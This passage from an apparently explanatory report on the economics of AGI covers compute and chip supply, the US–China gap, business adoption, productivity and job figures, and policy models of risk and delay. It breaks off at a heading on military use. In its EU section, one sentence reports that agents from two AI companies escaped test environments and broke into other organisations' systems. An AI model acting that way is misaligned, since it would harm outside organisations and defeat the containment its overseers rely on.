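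The right value is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues chose 3 because it is half the value implied by an earlier study of household saving. That study describes an adjustment that takes decades, and their model treats servers, offices and factories as one kind of capital. Compute has responded to high prices much faster than most capital does, with sales growing 2.5-fold a year. But Nvidia keeps 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, which is a clear sign of scarcity because that share would be hard to sustain if rivals could easily supply equivalent chips.

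The model probably understates the harm from slow building. It sets in advance the share of tasks that firms do with AI, but if compute were scarce and expensive, firms would use AI for fewer tasks. GDP would then be lower than in the table. The effect on wages is harder to predict, because fewer people would lose their jobs to machines.

### China and the United States

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By the formula above, a Chinese AGI as good as an American one would have about a seventh as many workers.

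The gap in production is larger still. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the computing power of Nvidia's H100. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be about 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

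A shortage of memory is the main reason Huawei can't make more AI chips. American export controls restrict what it can buy, and it has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. If it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Huawei has adapted by designing one version of the Ascend 950 around slower, more plentiful memory and reserving the faster, scarcer kind for a version used to generate answers. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Chinese memory production will have grown enough that the weakness of the chips themselves will be the bigger problem.

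Smuggling adds to China's supply of chips, but not enough to change the comparison. Trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI. At about $40,000 for a leading Nvidia chip, that is about 75,000 chips, while Nvidia sells millions. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as China makes in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent of Nvidia's compute.

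The site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of Colossus 2. It cost around $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at the Indiana site. China has plenty of electricity, so it can partly make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, if it can make enough.

The gap between American and Chinese chips is smaller for some kinds of work. Per dollar, the Ascend 950 has less than a third of the arithmetic capacity of Nvidia's B300 but about the same memory bandwidth, which often matters more when a model is writing an answer. Nvidia's better software probably widens the gap in practice. The American lead depends on factories in Taiwan, though Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply disruptions.

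### Could AI speed up the build-out?

If AI could design chips, plan factories and manage construction, it might remove the limits on its own supply. This is one way the feedback loops described earlier could reach the physical economy, and part of it has already begun. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have recently improved the circuits of production chips.

Chip design is the most promising part for AI to speed up, because it is mostly cognitive work and every improvement carries over to later chips. If AI doubled the pace of hardware progress, a dollar would buy 2.25 times as much compute each year as the year before, instead of 1.5 times. With flat spending, quarterly sales of compute would rise 11-fold in three years instead of 3.4-fold. Better designs also get more work out of each package, memory stack and megawatt, which eases several shortages.

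A new design takes a long time to become a working chip. TSMC has already scheduled its main manufacturing improvements for 2028 and 2029, and Huawei doesn't expect its first AI chip with stacked logic until 2030. Even a brilliant design in 2027 would have to go through testing, new production lines and the same packaging plants as other chips, so most of the benefit would probably come after 2030.

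AI can do less for construction. Suppose that design, permits and paperwork take six months of a two-year data centre project, and that AI reduced this to nothing. The project would still take 18 months, because concrete has to set and electricians have to connect the power. Saving six months would be useful, but companies could do it only once. Faster progress would need capable robots, which would also have to be built.

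The quicker way for AI to speed up the build-out is to earn revenue by doing valuable work, which can pay for more chips without new investors. This could have an effect within a year or two, because high prices already encourage suppliers of memory and power equipment to expand, but only if customers buy far more AI work than they do now.

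## How fast businesses put AI to use

In early autumn 2026, about a quarter of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Other measures of American adoption give 41, 56 or 78 percent. The figures differ mainly because "adoption" can mean four things, which have very different effects on output.

An insurance company might buy AI licences for all its staff, which gives them access to AI. The company counts as a user once a few of them tidy up emails with it. Staff might later draft three in ten claims letters with AI, and that share measures how deeply the company uses it. Finally, the company might reorganise claims handling so that AI settles the simple claims and people deal only with disputes. Most of the savings come from the deeper use and the reorganisation.

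| Meaning of adoption | What it counts | Recent American figure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Workers whose employer uses AI somewhere | 78% of workers, November 2025 |
| Any use | Firms or people that used AI at least once | 24% of firms, October 2026; 41% of workers, November 2025 |
| Depth of use | Share of a task's instances done with AI | about 10% of the work AI can affect, mid-2026 |
| Reorganised production | Firms that have redesigned their work around AI | no direct count |

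The figures for workers come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from the 10 percent estimate, which is the kind of figure the TFP formula requires. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports the 56 percent, which is the share of businesses in the payment company Ramp's data that paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American firms.

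### Counting firms, workers and work

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The share rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, because the largest firms are the most likely to use AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce.

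A plain count of the firms that use AI understates how many people work at such firms. But both numbers overstate how much work people do with AI, because a whole bank counts as a user even if just one marketing team used a chatbot once in two weeks. Among the firms that used AI, 57 percent did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only 12 percent of workers used generative AI every day in November 2025, according to Allen. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report in *Firm Data on AI* that executives in an international survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

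The trend in business use of AI is hard to follow because the Census Bureau changed the question it asks firms in November 2025. The bureau originally asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). The new question asks about AI use in any business function, and the share that said yes to it rose from 17.3 percent to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

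Then an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. In the next wave, from 19 October to 1 November, the share answering yes fell to 24.2 percent and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The bureau hasn't explained the rise in "do not know" answers. Among firms that gave a definite answer, use rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent, so AI use probably did not fall.

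A dip in AI use at large firms turned out to be temporary. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that business adoption was flat and had fallen sharply at the largest firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that use among firms with at least 250 employees then rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October.

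### The adoption curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Few firms use the technology at first, so others have little to copy. Adoption is fastest around the middle, when many firms have seen it work and many still lack it, and it slows when only reluctant firms remain. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

share of firms = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m))).

Here m is the date at which adoption reaches half its ceiling, and r is the speed of adoption. If every firm will eventually adopt, the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor every year. The Census figures imply that the odds grew from 0.21 to 0.33 in a little under 11 months, a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, half of American businesses would use AI by late 2028 and 90 percent by spring 2033.

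It is very hard to tell from early data what share of firms will eventually adopt AI. The Census trend gives 63 percent of firms using AI at the start of 2030 if all firms eventually adopt it, and 45 percent if only half ever do. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also projects that about 45 percent of its members' firms will use AI by the end of the decade, and over 80 percent of large ones, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

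Output depends on how much work firms do with AI, and nobody has tracked that for long enough to fit a curve. One can make a rough projection by starting from the 10 percent that Korinek and colleagues estimate for mid-2026 and assuming that its odds grow as fast as those of a measure with a known trend.

| If depth of use grows as fast as... | Yearly growth factor of the odds | Share of suitable work done with AI by 2030 |
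|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI daily (to November 2025) | 1.4 | 25% |
| Workers using generative AI at all (to November 2025) | 1.5 | 33% |
| All businesses using AI (to October 2026) | 1.7 | 39% |
| Businesses with 250 or more employees using AI (February to October 2026) | 2.0 | about 55% |

The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios assume 20, 40 and 60 percent, so current trends fit anything from a little above the modest scenario to a little below the extreme one. The slower rows are also the older ones. Depth of use could grow faster than the number of users, since existing users can do more with AI. But the first use is the easiest, and a firm that already writes its emails with AI may take years to let it handle claims.

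### Electrification and the J-curve

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that spread long before it raised productivity. New York's first public power station opened in 1882. According to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), the economist Paul David found that electrification did not raise the productivity of American factories until the 1920s, about four decades after it began.

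Steam-powered factories had one engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, and many put up new buildings to do so.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related effect, the productivity J-curve, in 2021. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises their point that technologies of this kind can require large, initially unmeasured investments in reorganisation before any measured gains appear.

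Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning the work. Output falls to 95 units, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent, because statisticians don't count the better way of working as output. If the redesign raises output to 110 units the next year, 10 percent above the original level, statisticians record a rise of almost 16 percent from the year before. The figures make the technology look worse than it is during the investment and better than it is afterwards.

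The J-curve can easily be used to excuse missing gains, because a useless technology would also show none. The size of the hidden investment offers a partial check. American executives expect their firms to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year, according to Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*. That is roughly 1 percent of what an average American worker produces in a year. Even if firms spent all of it on reorganisation, it could hide only about 1 percent of output, unless employees were also spending a lot of uncounted time on the change.

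### The argument that adoption sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the transformation more than how fast AI improves. If they are right, the arrival of AGI would matter less for output in the following few years than firms' ability to reorganise.

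Tests and surveys from spring 2026 show a wide gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that in March, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than a professional's on 83 percent of a set of 220 office tasks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in early May, only 34 percent of finance and insurance businesses and 14 percent of retailers had used AI in the previous two weeks.

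Reliability explains part of the gap. Tawil points out that if a system is right 99 percent of the time and nobody knows which 1 percent is wrong, a person may still have to check everything. Checking a legal brief or a financial model can take nearly as long as producing it.

Firms have to change how they work to use AI productively, though less so for small gains. Employees can use a chatbot without asking anybody, and the Census working paper reports that workers used AI in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms reported using it as a business. Alex Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that bottleneck tasks limit larger gains in individual jobs too. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it. If writing code takes 30 percent of the week, doubling the speed saves 15 percent of the week. Saving more requires changing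 the reviews and meetings too.

Finally, the argument assumes that organisations change slowly. Firms have to clean up data spread across old computer systems, decide who is responsible for AI's mistakes and retrain people, and some also need legal permission. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expected economic transformation to take decades. They relied heavily on precedents such as electricity, but the comparison is imperfect because factories had to wait for power stations and often for new buildings, while most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs.

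Kapoor and colleagues think the bottlenecks can change. They want researchers to ask how to speed up the clinical trials that delay new drugs, for example by simulating some of the testing on computers. The speed of adoption would then depend partly on choices people have yet to make.

### Could AI adoption be faster than past technologies?

Unlike an electric motor, AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as connecting old databases, writing missing software and preparing training material. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. The share of respondents who reported scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year at large organisations but stayed at 22 percent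 at smaller ones.

An AGI would take this much further, because planning a reorganisation is mostly cognitive work. But employees would still have to accept the change and managers would still have to trust it, so AI could shorten only part of the project, as with building data centres.

New firms built around AI from the start may also take customers from older ones that are slow to change. There are signs of this. Allen cites research that found a jump in the creation of AI-related businesses in 2023, and the smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to 19 employees. But new firms start small. Starting from 1 percent of an industry's sales, they would need about 15 years to reach half if their share grew by 30 percent a year, and fewer than six if it doubled every year. The faster case is plausible for translation or marketing, where customers can switch suppliers quickly,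 but much less so for hospitals.

Perhaps the best evidence for fast adoption is how quickly people have taken up AI so far. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, about half of Americans were using generative AI outside work. The share of American employees using AI at work rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 52 percent in May 2026, according to Gallup figures reported by 24 Chasa. Access and occasional use have spread quickly, but these figures don't measure whether production has changed.

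AI companies' revenue was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, which is harder to explain by occasional use. Customers who pay more every month are probably doing more work with AI. Still, Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investment. Revenue could therefore keep growing fast for some time while most of the economy changes little.

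Together, these replies make a forty-year delay unlikely for office work, especially after AGI, but they don't show that firms can keep up with AI progress. If capabilities advance as fast as the forecasts for 2027 suggest, most firms would still be using AI for much less than it could do, even if they took only three years to reorganise.

### Productivity so far

The measured productivity gains from AI are small. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain was about 0.29 percent, according to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*. Orrell reports that the study's October 2026 revision, which covers more countries, gives a larger gain of 0.2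 percentage points a year.

Orrell also reports an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok found that revenue per worker and profit margins have risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. He also found that productivity growth across the economy had not accelerated, after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

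In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) compared European countries from 2021 to 2025 and found that higher AI adoption went with higher labour productivity. The link was strongest for image recognition and for automating business processes. The Census working paper also reports that American firms that use AI in more business functions perform better commercially. Neither result proves that AI caused the difference, since well-run firms are likely to be both more productive and quicker to adopt new tools.

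The executives expect more from the next three years. In the earlier version of the survey, American executives predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by about 2.3 percent. That is closer to the 1.6 percent GDP gain by 2030 in the modest scenario than to the 8.3 percent gain in the substantial one. The American public is much more optimistic, with median answers to Korinek and colleagues' survey implying a gain of 8.6 percent. Executives know their own firms better than the public does, but they can't easily account for new competitors or for AI much better than today's.

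### Jobs so far

Most firms report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. In a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had decreased it and 95.7 percent reported no change, according to Tabarrok. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8, 2.6 and 94.6 percent. Only about 5 percent of firms were using AI then, yet 5.4 percent reported an effect, so some of the answers must be unreliable or refer to AI that the firm had stopped using.

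Young workers may be an exception. Tawil reports that Stanford researchers found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers since late 2022, but notes that other reputable sources dispute AI's effect on the labour market. A company that expects AI to do junior work can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, which would explain why older workers in the same occupations haven't been affected. By contrast, Ruan reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found only small effects on earnings and recorded hours in the first years of chatbot adoption.

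Executives in the earlier version of Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5 percent increase. Business Standard reports an estimate that the executives' figure would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. The estimate leaves out jobs at new firms and any jobs created elsewhere by lower prices and higher incomes.

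Korinek and colleagues see two ways to interpret AI's small effects on jobs so far. AI's impact may remain modest, or the economy may be at the beginning of a much larger change. Economy-wide averages can't yet show which is right, because the three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027.

Firms that have gone furthest with AI may give an earlier indication of its effect on jobs. In the Census working paper, firms that used AI across more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report job cuts. Once the researchers accounted for those two factors, employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link with job cuts. Only about 2 percent of firms have reduced employment because of AI so far, but if reorganisation causes the cuts, that share could rise quickly once many more firms reorganise.

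## What governments permit, restrict and use

In most places a hospital can't let AI prescribe medicine, however capable the AI is, because the law reserves prescribing for licensed people. Rules on using AI for particular tasks are one of four kinds of policy that shape the effects of AGI. Governments can also limit the development of frontier models, use AI themselves, and control exports of AI chips.

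### How each kind of policy works

Limits on development, such as caps on training compute, compulsory tests before a model's release, and pauses, mainly affect when AGI arrives. Each year of delay would cost 3 to 13 percent of GDP, depending on how much AGI would raise growth, but would give safety researchers and defenders against misuse another year to work.

Rules on how AI may be used affect how much work it does without changing when AGI arrives. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the TFP gain would fall from about 3.2 to about 2.2 percent if licensing laws barred AI from a third of the suitable tasks.

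Laws that require human sign-off create a bottleneck. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes on each patient, and AI takes over everything except a four-minute review that the law requires. The doctor can now see five times as many patients, but no further improvement in AI will raise that number. A sign-off rule that barely limits output today, when people check AI's work anyway, could limit it much more after AGI.

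Liability rules decide who pays for AI's mistakes, which can affect whether firms adopt it. Suppose AI saves an insurer $20 on each claim, but on one claim in a thousand it makes a $30,000 mistake that a person would not have made. If the insurer pays for every mistake, the mistakes cost it an average of $30 a claim, so it keeps its staff. If the law makes the AI developer pay half, the insurer's cost falls to $15 a claim and it switches to AI, at least until the developer raises its price to cover its share. Clear liability rules can also speed up adoption, because firms can insure against a risk once they know who bears it.

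Governments are large employers and customers, so their own use of AI counts towards adoption, though military use matters mostly for security. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to offer federal services through an AI chatbot on America.gov, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Statisticians measure most public services by what they cost, because nobody sells them. If a tax office did the same work with half the staff, measured GDP would fall until the other half found new jobs.

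Export controls restrict which countries can buy the best chips. They limit how many AI workers a rival country could run and, less directly, how soon it could build its own AGI.

### The price of keeping AI as a tool

The strictest rule on use would forbid AI to work on its own. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), estimated the cost of such a rule by comparing two hypothetical economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, autonomous agents do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can create more of them by buying more compute.

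Both economies follow the same equation:

output = capital^0.35 × (technology × workers)^0.65.

Doubling the number of workers, with everything else fixed, raises output by 57 percent. In Tool World the workforce grows with the population, by 0.7 percent a year at first and 0.5 percent by 2045. In Agent World each agent counts as one to ten extra workers. The number of agents is the stock of computing hardware multiplied by the number of agents each unit can run. Hardware prices fall by 15 percent a year, so a given budget buys enough hardware to run more agents every year.

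Technology improves through research. Tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, whereas an agent can work alone and do as much research as one to 20 people.

Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges. The table summarises 1,000 runs.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
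|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average GDP in 2045, compared with no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The gap in annual growth between Agent World and Tool World averages 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. Sytsma's detailed results put Agent World's GDP in 2045 at 3.55 times Tool World's. Sytsma also gives the ratio as 3.6, nearly four and three, of which 3.6 is accurate to one decimal place and three is loose rounding.

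Even the average ratio of 3.6 is a poor guide to a typical run. An economy that grows at 5.8 percent a year instead of 2.0 percent is only 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and the median growth rates imply a ratio of about 1.7. The average ratio is higher because compounding magnifies the extreme runs. If one run grew at 2 percent and another at 9.6 percent, their average growth would be 5.8 percent, but their average GDP after 20 years would be 2.6 times that of an economy growing at 2 percent. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World ends up hundreds of times as rich or more.

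Most of the differences between runs come from the number of agents a unit of compute can support and the share of GDP spent on computing hardware. Sytsma varies the first by a factor of a thousand and the second from 0.3 to 10 percent. A ban on autonomous agents would therefore slow growth only slightly if hardware were scarce. In 2 percent of runs, with inefficient agents and little compute, Tool World even grew slightly faster.

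Partial use of agents brings little benefit in this model. Growth barely improved when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but by 2045 it was much faster when they made up at least 90 percent. Sytsma gives different figures for that advantage, at more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points. A law that kept people in half of all research jobs would give up most of the gain.

The comparison probably exaggerates the cost of restricting AI. In Sytsma's equations, AI tools help only researchers, so a nurse who uses AI to finish her charts in half the time adds nothing to output. Tool World is 3 percent richer in 2045 than an economy without AI, while the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues has a gain of 1.6 percent by 2030. Sytsma is also more optimistic about research. In his equation, an economy with a 10 percent larger stock of ideas needs about 5 percent more research effort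 to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Korinek and colleagues put the increase at 31 percent, though both papers cite Nicholas Bloom and colleagues as the source.

More important, Sytsma assumes that agents in Agent World do what people want and cause no large-scale harm. He also leaves out unemployment and political backlash. The 3.8 points therefore count the losses from caution but not its benefits.

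Sytsma then estimates that Tool World would be the better choice if those uncounted benefits were worth more than a threshold of between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. The threshold is lower for people who dislike risk more, because so much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few exceptionally good runs. Sytsma suggests that this is a low threshold if the danger is human extinction. But the calculation stops at 2045, and letting the difference in growth continue afterwards raises the range to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

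He also estimates that if agents could start multiplying a year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. That figure includes all of Agent World's growth, even the 2 percent a year that would happen anyway. Without that 2 percent, the gain is about a third of a year's GDP, which is still a powerful incentive to hurry.

### The case for gradual adoption

If nobody knows how harmful a technology will be, waiting gives people time to find out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of this choice. A new technology grows faster than the old one but might turn out to be dangerous, in which case some industries that have adopted it can't go back. An industry should adopt the technology when

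extra output now > chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

In one example, a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and half of the industries using the technology then can't switch back. The initial yearly risk of being stuck in a disaster is therefore 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40.

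Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the paper's formula implies that about 3 percent of industries should be using the new one after 20 years and 78 percent after 40. A more powerful technology should usually spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and its large future benefits make a short delay relatively unimportant. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead, only about 30 percent of industries should be using it after 40 years, and full adoption should take almost 60 years.

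Those long waits depend heavily on the assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman require the new technology to grow more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which they set at 4 percent, so their example can't represent an economy growing by 5 percent a year, let alone 15 percent. They also assume that people learn about the danger over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. The conclusion that depends least on these assumptions is that the most dangerous uses should come last.

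Private firms won't follow that order on their own, because they bear only part of the harm they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes that differ by industry or, where governments lack the information to set them, a "regulatory sandbox". Under the sandbox, industries where a failure would do little damage may use the technology freely, and the others have to wait until a set date. The American government uses the same term for nearly the opposite. Its 2025 AI Action Plan promotes sandboxes as part of a "try-first" culture that extends to regulated industries, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*.

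Chad Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered a harsher risk: that AI might kill everyone. In his simplest model, society should keep using AI as long as

extra growth per year > yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, judging by what they pay to avoid risks. That is roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI adds 10 percent a year to consumption and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, the gain is worth 10 percent of consumption and the expected loss is worth 6 percent, so society should continue. At a 2 percent yearly chance, the expected loss rises to 12 percent and society should stop at once. Jones describes these risk figures as "completely made up".

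As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop running AI. That point depends on their risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In Jones's example, people with a risk aversion of 1 should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

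A second version of the model has a single, one-time risk. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, but longer lives justify a much larger one because the possible loss is also a loss of life.

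### Forgone growth and foreign competition

People who favour speed can also cite Jones's table. If AGI would halve the death rate, a government that waited 40 years would lose not only income but also people whom an earlier AGI might have saved. This argument is strongest when the delay is long and the risk is low. But Jones's model only compares using AI with not using it, and he notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In most rows of the table, a two-year delay would seem worthwhile if it halved the chance of extinction.

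Another objection is that people learn about a technology mainly by using it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites work by Joshua Gans in which such learning generally favours faster adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning and conclude that the safest policy for a government that can't see what companies know is to cap how fast the technology can scale up and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. It is also the only such policy that the government would still have reason to follow later. Adjusting the cap may be the hard part, since political institutions can be slow to act. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree.

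Pausing development can also be dangerous, because existing models keep running and people can still misuse them. Gan cites Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who show that faster progress can lower the total risk if it shortens a dangerous period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) therefore compares the benefit of what researchers learn during a month of delay with the risk of the month itself. Suppose the remaining work carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and a month of safety research would cut that chance by a twentieth, or half a percentage point. A pause then makes sense only if an idle month carries less risk than that.

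Governments might also make AGI safer without delaying it. Gan models a company that divides its compute among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change the arrival date. In Gan's example, customers give up about two months' worth of service over 18 months, and the company does much of the extra safety work early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. These figures rest on assumed risks, not measurements. Slowing research becomes the cheaper option for a company that already spends most of its compute on research, as one frontier company's 2026 accounts suggest it does.

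Foreign competition limits how long any country can wait. Dario Amodei wants democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's report on his January 2026 essay. He proposes export controls as a way to do both. He argues that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that companies will probably build powerful AI during those years, so there is "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's industry, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

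The controls seem to have limited China's scale more than its speed. America's sevenfold lead in AI compute equals about two years of growth at the recent pace, yet Chinese models trail by only about seven months. China might therefore build its own AGI soon after America does, even if it could run far fewer copies. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, so this comparison doesn't measure their full effect.

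The value of US export controls also depends on when AGI arrives. Epoch AI expects China's shortage of advanced memory to ease by 2028. If AGI arrived in 2027, it would come while the controls still limited China, but by 2032 Chinese factories may be making substitutes for much of what the controls block. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, which is a reason to check his argument, though the figures on chip production come from other people.

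Controls and pauses also affect each other. If American companies paused for longer than their seven-month lead, Chinese companies could catch up, though with much less compute. A longer lead allows a longer pause, and a pause that China joined would not use up the lead.

### American commitments in late 2026

The United States relies mostly on promises from companies. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government can examine frontier models before their release. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a committee of independent board members. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of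 AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to set up the team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by then.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A pass from one company's auditor may therefore mean less than a pass from another's. The heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. For now the accord changes neither the arrival date nor adoption.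 It could delay a model if an auditor found a serious fault and the company chose to fix it before release.

Trump's statements on AI have varied. He called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14, the Associated Press reported. In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they don't leave the country far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. A task force he announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027, and its findings may show which position lasts.

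Policy statements alone do not change when AGI arrives or how widely it is adopted, but they make binding federal limits on development unlikely in the near term. The 2025 Action Plan probably has more effect, because it encourages adoption in regulated industries and eases environmental permitting for data centres. However, Mondaq notes that the federal government may be unable to relieve companies of state and local AI laws.

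### The European Union

Under binding European rules, the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, so it might not cover such tests.

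These powers mainly affect adoption in Europe. The Commission can keep a model off the European market but has much less control over training elsewhere. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that Europe hosts only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute and that its AI companies trail the frontier by six to twelve months. A company that valued the European market might still change how it tests models everywhere, which could slow development slightly.

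### The Pentagon and military use

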